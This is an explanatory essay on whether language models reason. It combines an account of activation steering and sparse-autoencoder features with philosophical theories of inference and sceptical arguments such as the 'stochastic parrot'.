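# Do language models reason? The philosophical debate and the evidence from steering their internal features

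## How language models produce reasoned and steered text

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Since 2022, users have known how to make these models write out intermediate steps before an answer, and since 2024, companies have released models that do so unprompted. The industry calls this reasoning, but philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether the name fits. Newer experiments that bear on this dispute use steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it writes and observe whether the reasoning-like text appears, disappears or changes course.

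Suppose a bakery fills six trays with eight rolls each and sells six of the rolls. How many remain? If the prompt asks for the answer without explanation, a model writes "42" and stops, though small models often write a wrong number. If the prompt asks it to think step by step, it writes that six times eight is 48 and that 48 minus six is 42. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model also writes the steps when the prompt forbids them, if researchers add a fixed list of numbers to its internal state as it begins to write. It is hard to say anything useful about whether any of these, the bare answer, the prompted steps or the steered steps, counts as reasoning without knowing roughly what happens between the prompt and the text.

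### Tokens, layers and activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which need not mean anything on their own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer revises the vector using information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vector for a token at a given layer is called the model's activation at that token and layer.

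Each layer reads the vector from a shared stream and adds its own contribution instead of overwriting it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way, and the later layers process it along with everything else. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

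### Written steps

A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further, first on examples of prompts and good responses, and then on human rankings of its output.

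The steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. This began as a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers found in 2022 that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better when the prompt included worked examples or simply asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering, typically by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. How much this training adds to the base model is an open question, and steering is one way to investigate it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) add vectors to a base model to induce the behaviours of a reasoning model.

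In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit of writing out steps to a model's limited depth. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so much work before it produces each token. Some problems need more steps as the input gets longer. The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each token the model writes allows another pass through all the layers, with earlier results now available as text. In the bakery problem, the model can use "48" as an input to the subtraction once it has written it down. A model that answers directly has to carry the 48 in its activations, if it computes the 48 at all.

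The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects what led to the answer, and they have to test for that separately.

To measure whether written steps help, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five recur in work on steering and reasoning:

- **GSM8K**: grade-school word problems like the bakery one, each needing several arithmetic operations and ending in a single number.
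- **MATH500**: 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with fifteen questions, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999.
- **BBH** (BIG-Bench Hard): a collection of tasks on which earlier models did badly, among them working out the order of three objects from a few clues.
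- **GPQA**: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with four options, so that guessing scores about 25%.

Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small gains or even losses elsewhere. Prompting for steps does not consistently help on GPQA, which depends heavily on specialist knowledge. A steering method that raises scores on GSM8K without changing them on GPQA may therefore have the same effect as a step-by-step prompt.

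### Finding a direction to steer with

Steering rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If *h* is the activation at some layer, *v* a direction and α a number that sets the strength, the steered activation is

h' = h + αv

A negative α pushes the other way. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in choosing *v*.

The older recipe takes two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, records the activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other:

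v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces the use of contrasting prompts to build steering vectors from Activation Addition, which used a single pair of prompts and added the vector at one token position, to Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position the model generates. Averaging cancels differences peculiar to one pair but not those that recur in every pair. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that these recurring differences usually include length, syntax, answer format and task framing as well as the intended concept.

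The warning applies with some force to reasoning. He and colleagues build one such vector from GSM8K problems, posing each problem once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to go step by step. For the Llama models, the step-by-step prompt is also longer, calls the model a "logical reasoning assistant" instead of a "helpful assistant", and dictates the wording of the final sentence. Any of these differences can end up in *v*. Wang and colleagues show how much work a cleaner contrast takes, even for single words. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they give the model two lists of clues that share "money" and "finance" but differ in words such as "teller" and "bonds". Their filters reject about three quarters of the candidate pairs. It is less clear what a matched pair would look like for reasoning, where the difference in format is a large part of what people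 notice.

The other recipe starts without a contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, a feature being a direction that researchers associate with a concept or behaviour. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a value *f* for each feature in the dictionary, setting negative values to zero. The decoder holds one direction *d* per feature and rebuilds the activation from them:

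x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where *b* is a constant vector. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that without the penalty, many small positive values could survive and the representation would stay dense. The penalty favours reconstructing each activation from only a few features, which researchers hope a person can recognise.

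Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The features come without names, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, propose a label, and then check it by steering. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held it at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet wrote that it was the bridge. Another responded to computer functions that add numbers. The team held it at five times its maximum while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Steering a single feature can therefore change both an answer and the model's written justification for it.

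The reconstruction is imperfect. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To avoid feeding the reconstruction error into the model, He and colleagues reconstruct the activation twice, with and without the chosen feature raised, and add only the difference between the two. If the other features keep their values, that difference is a multiple of the feature's own direction *d*, and the procedure is again h' = h + αv, with *d* as *v*. In suppression, researchers instead remove a feature's contribution to the activations to see what the model can no longer do.

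Confounded prompts are still a problem with a sparse autoencoder. To find features linked to reasoning, He and colleagues compare each feature's average value under the direct and step-by-step prompts and shortlist those that differ most. The autoencoder separates the overall difference into pieces, which helps because researchers can test each one on its own, but the shortlist still comes from the same two prompts.

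### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "42" and "First". After the model processes the bakery problem and the instruction to answer directly, its activation is (2, 1). The first coordinate is the score for "42", and the second is the score for "First". Softmax gives "42" a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and "First" the remaining 27%, so the model answers at once most of the time.

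Now steer with v = (0, 1) and α = 3:

h' = (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 4)

The probability of "42" falls to e² / (e² + e⁴), about 12%, and that of "First" rises to about 88%. The model now usually starts by writing steps instead of answering immediately. Subtracting the same vector gives (2, −2) and raises the probability of "42" to about 98%. If the program always picks the most likely token, the output stays the same until α passes 1, and then the whole response changes.

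The vector (0, 1) contains nothing about trays or rolls, and it would raise "First" just as much for a problem about trains. Once the model writes "First", the word becomes part of the input, and the model's unaltered weights produce whatever arithmetic follows. Real steering is more complicated because activations have thousands of coordinates and researchers usually intervene at a middle or late layer, so the remaining layers transform the added vector before it reaches the scores. Still, He and colleagues observed much the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, the most likely first tokens on a GSM8K problem included "$", "16" and "12". When they steered a single feature at layer 19, and only at the first step of writing, "Let" became the most likely.

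### Three questions about reasoning

People who call one of the bakery answers reasoning may mean quite different things. They may mean that the text states good reasoning, in which it starts from what the problem gives, each step follows, and the conclusion is right. A careful reader can judge this from the text alone, and the same standard applies to prompted and steered steps. An answer of just "42" states no reasoning.

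They may instead mean that the process that produced the text was reasoning. The text is much weaker evidence for this, since a photocopier can reproduce a proof without working through it, and a mathematician can work out a proof but write down only the result. A model that answers directly, without writing out any steps, may therefore still have reasoned. According to Pan and colleagues, several research groups have traced how models answer questions that require combining two facts, and found that early layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it, even though these steps don't appear in the text. Other models, or the same models on other questions, go directly from the subject to the answer through a learned association.

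In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that research on language models conflates two meanings of "reasoning". The literature defines it as a logical and systematic process, but in practice the word has come to mean a format of output. That seems right about usage. Højer also concludes that the process inside the models is not reasoning by those definitions, which is a stronger claim and needs a separate argument.

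Another question is whether the model is a reasoner, something that holds beliefs and draws conclusions from them. *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, a workshop report from c:o/re, a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, asks whether anything without beliefs can be a reasoner. Some philosophers would say that reasoning requires a reasoner. Others allow for reasoning in unconscious processes and in animals, and Millière and Buckner point out that whether language models count as reasoning depends heavily on which view one takes.

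Much of the public debate is about how the models reach their answers. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that his company's model reasons as a human would, while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the chain of thought to mumbling that jogs the memory. Both accept that the models solve hard problems. Steering is relevant to their disagreement because it changes something inside the model while the question stays the same, so any difference in the answer must come from that change. However, steering cannot establish what standard a process must meet to count as reasoning.

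## What philosophers require of reasoning

In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian describes a woman who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. Philosophers who disagree with Boghossian have continued to use the example. They all agree that the woman is reasoning but disagree about what makes it reasoning. The answer determines what a language model would have to do, besides write the sentence, to reason from the rain to the wet streets.

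Reasoning requires more than one thought causing another. Boghossian borrows a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, and realising that it is her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Inference can be missing even when one thought leads directly to another. In Boghossian's second case, whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't concluding anything either. This looks like an associative transition, in which one representation activates another through a learned link rather than through a rule or a reason. Most accounts of reasoning try to explain what the woman has that the depressive lacks.

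### The taking condition

Boghossian answers that the depressive does not take his fun to support the thought about suffering. Under his taking condition, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He adapts the idea from Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Frege's wording fails to count some bad reasoning as inference, since nobody can be aware of a justification that doesn't exist. Under Boghossian's condition, the woman still infers if she is wrong about the rain, or if the rain is a poor reason for her conclusion.

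The motive for this condition is that reasoning seems to be something a person does to work out what her beliefs support. Boghossian adds two facts that the condition would explain. First, a mathematician should worry if she hears that her premises do not guarantee her conclusion, but a scientist may not mind, because he only took his premises to make his conclusion likely. Second, no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because without a proof nobody can see that it follows from them.

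It is much harder to say what taking is. The obvious candidate is a further belief that links the premises to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 what happens if the reasoner has to use this belief as a premise. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise linking them to it. The tortoise accepts that one too, and then asks for another. With the rain, the list would begin:

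1. Rain fell overnight.
2. If rain fell overnight, the streets are wet.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

The woman still has to move from the premises to the conclusion, no matter how long the list of premises gets.

Another proposal is that a person infers by following a rule, such as modus ponens: from "p" and "if p, then q", conclude "q". Boghossian finds this attractive but thinks it is circular, because following a rule itself requires inference. To follow a policy of answering every email at once, and not merely happen to comply with it, a person has to grasp what the policy requires, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that she must reply. One could say instead that a person who infers is disposed to move from such premises to such conclusions, but Boghossian replies that this is just one thought regularly causing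 another, as in the case of the depressive. In 2012 he settled for treating rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse further, and admitted that this makes it difficult to see what natural process inference could be.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more hopeful. He now thinks that taking rests on intuition. It strikes the woman, without any earlier inference, that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too. She needs no further inference to act on this intuition either, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left hits one without first deducing that he should. The taking may also be tacit, as when someone who once learned the steps for unlocking a phone now follows them while thinking about something else. The tennis example shows that a general intention can guide behaviour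 without a regress, but it doesn't explain how, which anyone looking for the same thing in a machine would need to know.

Several philosophers would give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious mechanisms cannot satisfy it, and concludes that it should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that it may be coherent but argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for a theory of inference. It is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe it", which philosophers call Moore's paradox, and similarly absurd to assert "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". A good theory should explain why. *Inference and the taking condition* proposes a smaller change,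 treating taking as an aspect of believing rather than a separate belief.

Critics often object that the condition rules out too much. Boghossian tries to show that children can meet it. In his example, a child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding elsewhere. He thinks even young children understand "so" well enough to do this. He excludes animals, but Hilary Kornblith disagrees, citing the piping plover, a bird that lures predators from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. The plover stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless, and Kornblith calls this reasoning. Boghossian replies that the inference that matters for the theory of knowledge is something the thinker controls and can be responsible for, and he doubts that the bird could have done otherwise. He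 notes that digestion can also go well or badly, but people are not directly responsible for how they digest.

He excludes the human visual system for the same reason. He also excludes machines, in a single sentence, because people hold the designers, builders or users responsible rather than the machine. This observation about current practice falls well short of an argument that no machine could take premises to support a conclusion.

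To meet the taking condition, a language model would have to hold beliefs about the rain and the streets, take the first to support the second, and reach its conclusion for that reason. Millière and Buckner note that it is controversial whether models have beliefs, and that if they have none, they cannot reason in this sense. Boghossian rejects the proposal that a person's reason for a belief is whatever she would cite if asked. Her answer may be very good evidence of her reason, but the reason must have helped to produce the belief, and nothing she would say afterwards can make that so. The same argument applies to a model's written explanation of its answer, so writing "because it rained" when a user asks would not be enough to meet the condition.

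### Built-in rules

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) start from psychology, where much of what looks like inference is fast and unconscious. They describe someone so absorbed in a book that she doesn't notice the apartment door open and close, yet looks up believing that her roommate is home. Her nosy landlord is the one who usually comes in, but she knows he is abroad. If she were only associating, she should have thought of the landlord. She seems to have combined what she heard with what she knew, without being aware of the sound or of making an inference.

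They also cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a statement of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, then "p" for a twentieth of a second, masked before and after so that they did not consciously see it. This made "q" easier to process. Showing "q" in the same way did not make "p" easier to process. The opening statement mentioned both, so a mere association between them should have worked in both directions. The pattern fits modus ponens, which allows the step from "p" to "q" but not the reverse.

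To capture cases like these, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a bare inferential transition. A step from mental state A to mental state B is one if it meets three clauses:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they are built from parts as a sentence is.
2. The system has a built-in rule, and A fits the "if" side of the rule and B the "then" side because of how A and B are structured.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the step.

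A sentence such as "Bananas are often yellow" can be divided correctly, into words and phrases, or incorrectly. A picture of a banana has no incorrect division, because every piece of it still shows part of the scene. Rules of inference depend only on the structure of the premises and on logical words like "if" and "not", so modus ponens works the same way whether the premises are about rain or bananas.

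In the rain example, a thinker could get from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" in three ways. The first is by association, because the two thoughts have so often occurred together. Repeatedly presenting rain without wet streets would weaken the association, but argument would not. The second is by a fixed rule that goes from rain to wet streets. Experience could not undo this rule, so it is not an association, but it is not a logical rule either, because it is specifically about rain. The thinker makes an inference only in the third case, where she has both "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet", and their structure triggers modus ponens.

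Oddly, this means that a person who goes straight from the rain to the wet streets, without representing the conditional, has not inferred anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the parallel result for someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". Boghossian (2018) writes out the rain inference as a step from one belief to another with no conditional in between. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would therefore classify much everyday thinking differently from Boghossian.

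The account avoids Carroll's regress because the rule never appears as a premise. Instead, the mind is built so that thoughts with one structure lead to thoughts with another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this already amounts to an implicit form of taking. They reserve a richer form for people who are also disposed to endorse the step, and illustrate the difference with a logician who has come to believe that modus ponens is invalid. She would still find herself concluding that the streets are wet, but she would reject the inference that led her there.

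By "built in", Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean that a system would follow a rule if nothing interfered. Many things can interfere, including limits on memory, brain damage and other mental systems, so a system may often break a rule that is built into it. They allow that a mind could have a rule built in even if the rule described only a small percentage of the steps that mind actually tends to make, and they compare such cases to a person with aphasia who knows English perfectly well but cannot produce a sentence. A system can also regularly behave in line with a rule it does not contain.

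This is reasonable as psychology, but it makes the account difficult to test from behaviour. A system's score on logic problems, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether it has the rule. The account does require errors to come from another system or from a lower level, such as the neurons, so anyone who excuses a model's mistakes in this way should be able to say what interfered. It also assumes that minds contain sentence-like representations, which some researchers deny.

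A language model would qualify if its internal states represented the two premises in a structured form and a general rule, operating on that structure, produced the conclusion. The model's written text is already made of sentences, which would help meet the first condition, but the second depends on what inside the model turns "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" into the next sentence. Whether models have anything like the required structure inside them is disputed.

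### Computation that does not depend on content

Nicholas Shea makes a broader distinction between two styles of computation. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a content-specific computation is valid only because of the particular contents of its input and output. A model performs one when it has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which doesn't help it complete any other sentence. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are. Modus ponens is an example, but the procedure does not have to be a rule of logic, and the representations do not have to resemble sentences. A bare inferential transition is a special case that must meet both of these conditions.

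Boghossian uses the following inference to show that people grasp general rules, but it is also a useful comparison with the rain example. If something is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, it has no Cauchy surface. This is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, so it has no Cauchy surface. Someone who doesn't know what these physics terms mean can still see that the conclusion follows. A learned link between rain and wet streets would give the right answer about the streets but wouldn't help here, whereas a procedure that ignores content would handle both.

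In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea describes a basic deep network as trained to have many dispositions to give particular outputs for particular inputs. He considers this a good model of some things people do automatically, but thinks that human-like intelligence needs more. In his view, human conceptual reasoning uses both content-specific and non-content-specific computation, and each makes up for weaknesses of the other.

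Psychologists have found that content affects how people reason. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people accept an invalid argument more readily if its conclusion is believable, and do better on a logic puzzle about checking for underage drinkers than on an equivalent one about letters and numbers. If being influenced by content meant that someone wasn't reasoning, people would reason much less often than we usually assume. So evidence that a model's answer depends on content doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning.

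Shea's distinction is perhaps more useful as a tool than as a definition of reasoning. Copying out whichever word follows "Name:" on a form works for any name, but few people would call it reasoning. The distinction lets researchers ask fairly clearly whether the process that takes a language model from the rain to the wet streets also operates when the subject changes. To find out, they can vary the problem or look for a shared process inside the model.

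### Inference without language

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), Cameron Buckner tries to describe the least that could count as inference. He wants to include animals and infants, who have no language and probably no logical rules of the kind Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. His main example, which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) retell in *How LLMs Might Think*, is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, whose kick is dangerous, but these lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed, because it cannot kick. The sight of a giraffe is therefore an ambiguous cue, which a lioness has to interpret from the setting. She judges that the scene is similar to those of past successful hunts, and acts on that judgement.

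For Buckner, the most basic form of inference is a judgement of this kind, which sorts the present situation into a category by its similarity to past ones. He treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. The judgement still depends on how the lioness sees the situation, and Buckner thinks that this partly fills the role of Boghossian's taking. She can also judge wrongly. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has left a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, but the lioness can't see the difference. She attacks and gets kicked in the head. On this account, she still made an inference, though a bad one.

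In the rain example, the account doesn't require the woman to use a conditional or modus ponens. She hears water in the gutters, recognises the kind of morning on which the streets are wet, and reaches for her boots. A dog that hesitates at the door might be doing something similar. If she knows that her street has a roof over it, she chooses different shoes when she hears the same sound. This sensitivity to context distinguishes her from someone in whom the sound of water simply triggers the thought of boots.

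It is unclear how much association must be refined before it becomes inference. Buckner's view makes this a matter of degree, which is plausible for animals but leaves hard cases undecided, and a language model is probably one of them. His account is also mainly about choosing actions, and like Gottlieb and colleagues, he assumes that something similar holds for forming beliefs. Millière and Buckner require that general procedures, sensitive to structure, guide a language model's changes of internal state, and that the model do more than activate memorised pairs of input and output. The structure does not need to resemble a sentence, so this requirement is much easier to meet than the three clauses, although it still concerns what happens inside the model.

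### Judging by the conversation

Interpretationists start from a system's behavior rather than its internal workings. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. A chess player does this when she assumes that the program she is playing against wants to protect its queen. Suppose a user tells a model that it rained overnight and asks which shoes to wear. The model recommends boots because the streets will be wet, then withdraws the advice when the user mentions that the street is a covered arcade. The easiest way to make sense of the exchange is to say that the model drew a conclusion from the rain and then revised it.

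Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong view related to this one in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, the argument starts from the fact that people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question. By the same everyday standards, language models answer questions all the time, which gives strong initial justification for saying that they really do. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so the justification extends to those as well, and presumably to reasoning.

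Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this a direct argument and instead start from existing theories of belief and desire, checking whether models satisfy them. They think interpretationism gives less support than it may appear to for attributing beliefs and desires to models. The crucial question for them is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. A model that recommends boots, then sandals when the user rewords the question, is hard to interpret as believing anything about the streets. They find the evidence for stability suggestive but not decisive.

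The usual objection is that good conversation can come from the wrong kind of process. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It would give the same advice about boots, including the change of mind about the arcade, without working anything out. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. That seems right, but conversation alone is still not enough, because telling a model from a Blockhead requires knowing something about how it produces its answers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the justification was only ever initial and that discovering a lookup table would overturn it, but then the internal process would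 still matter.

Gottlieb and colleagues also warn about arguing from a model's abilities to the conclusion that it reasons. Seeing requires inference because the eye receives too little information to determine what is out there, and the early visual system has to fill the gap. But nobody thinks the person herself makes these inferences. Likewise, even if giving good advice about shoes required inference somewhere in the system, that wouldn't show that the model itself had made one.

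### Consciousness and the verbal part of the dispute

Boghossian's is the only one of these accounts that ties reasoning closely to consciousness. His 2012 paper covers only reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she is moving from some beliefs to others, though he later allows the taking itself to be tacit. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum built their account around unconscious inference. Shea's distinction is about kinds of computation, Buckner's lioness needs only to categorise what she sees, and Dennett's test concerns prediction. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers and cognitive scientists who study the question think that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but on most of these accounts a lack of consciousness would not settle whether the models reason.

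Millière and Buckner also warn that possible verbal disputes over "reasoning" muddle the debate. The disagreement between Boghossian and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum is partly verbal, since the two sides could agree on everything that happened in the woman's head and still use the word differently. Suppose her mind moves from the rain to the wet streets by modus ponens while she is thinking about something else, and she could not say how she got there. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call this an inference. Boghossian would not, but he concedes in 2012 that some such mechanism may perfectly describe the fast, automatic thinking that psychologists call System 1, and in 2018 he says that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that the transitions they call inferences may not satisfy a richer philosophical notion of reasoning.

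These philosophers disagree about more than how to use the word "reasoning". Boghossian suspects that reasoning in his sense may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture as consciousness is, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that built-in rules already perform the main function of taking. Which notion people have in mind also matters in practice, because responsibility is relevant to whether to blame a model for bad advice but largely irrelevant to whether to trust it on an unfamiliar problem.

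Millière and Buckner call the case that language models reason tenuous if reasoning requires beliefs and endorsement. If it requires only structured inferential steps, they see increasingly suggestive evidence that these models can meet the standard in principle, if not in practice. How a given model gets from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is a question of fact under any definition. If it relies on a link that it learned from text about weather, it may well fail to make the same kind of inference about an unfamiliar subject, such as Malament–Hogarth space-times.

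## Arguments that next-word predictors cannot reason

Some critics argue, without relying on experiments, that nothing a language model does could count as reasoning. They base this on how the models work and how developers train them, which is largely undisputed.

### Only predicting the next word

The best-known argument has four steps:

1. A language model works by predicting the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all it does.
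3. Predicting the next token is not reasoning.
4. So a language model does not reason.

Hardly anyone rejects the first step, that language models predict the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that does this, in a chapter on using such machines to solve specific tasks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, but grants that the description is accurate at the level of the mechanism.

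Critics object to the second step. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but also valuable. Millière and Buckner call the step the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what it does. The point about further training doesn't apply to base models, so the objection depends mostly on the point about objectives.

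A sceptic could repair the argument by adding that token prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this begs the question. If "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has granted that models do these things, which she set out to deny. If it doesn't, she has assumed that they do neither. But she seems able to avoid this dilemma by describing the behaviour neutrally, as writing "42" after the bakery problem, and claiming that prediction explains it without any reasoning.

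*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) answers this version. It argues that prediction would make reasoning superfluous only if the two explanations competed and the one that mentions only prediction were better. It is hard to see why they would compete. The firing of neurons explains why the woman concluded that the streets were wet, but few people think this shows that she wasn't reasoning. Predicting a token can also be a reasoning task. In a correct solution to the bakery problem, the token after "six times eight is" is "48". Training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, so the penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 if *p* is 0.99. A model can reduce the penalty by memorising the sentence or by multiplying, and the objective doesn't determine which it learns.

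Prediction isn't clearly the better explanation either, since it would account for "47" just as well as "42". In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone doesn't explain why the baseball model gives poor advice on whisking eggs. A sceptic who expects a model to fail when the numbers in a problem change is relying on a different hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns. That hypothesis is testable, but it doesn't follow from token prediction.

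Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that this kind of debunking sometimes works. If a model reports feeling pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain the report completely. A sceptic might explain the chain of thought the same way, since a model trained on worked solutions will write "first" and "therefore" whether or not it reasons. This explains the style well, but it explains correct answers to new problems less well, because imitating the look of a solution doesn't produce the right answer.

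Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also ask why the sceptic says that a model only predicts tokens, rather than that it only multiplies numbers. Presumably it is because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens. But developers then adjust the model again to answer questions and give advice, so by the same standard it does those things too. They compare this to Play-Doh, a wallpaper cleaner that became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. This is a reasonable account of what chatbots are for, but something can have a function without the ability to perform it, as a lie detector may be unable to detect lies.

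Some of the appeal of the argument may come from imagining a system that never looks past the next word. In *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here’s why* (2023), Carpenter observes that people also generally speak one word at a time. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

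A novelist who plans every chapter in advance also fits this formula. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test can distinguish stretches of a model's text from stretches of its training text, the model's next-token predictions can be improved. For example, if a model's sums are wrong more often than those in its training text, a program that checks arithmetic could distinguish the two, so better next-token prediction must be possible. Training on single tokens therefore creates pressure to get longer passages right. But the theorem concerns only the text, not the process that produces it.

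None of this is evidence that models do reason. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. Cappelen and Dever think this impression of understanding soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that more consistent conversation might only make the illusion stronger.

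### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Emily Bender explained that the metaphor describes a system that haphazardly fits together what it has seen in training data. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber separate this complaint from the complaint that models are "only predicting the next word", though people often treat the two as the same. Real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, and a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to what they mean.

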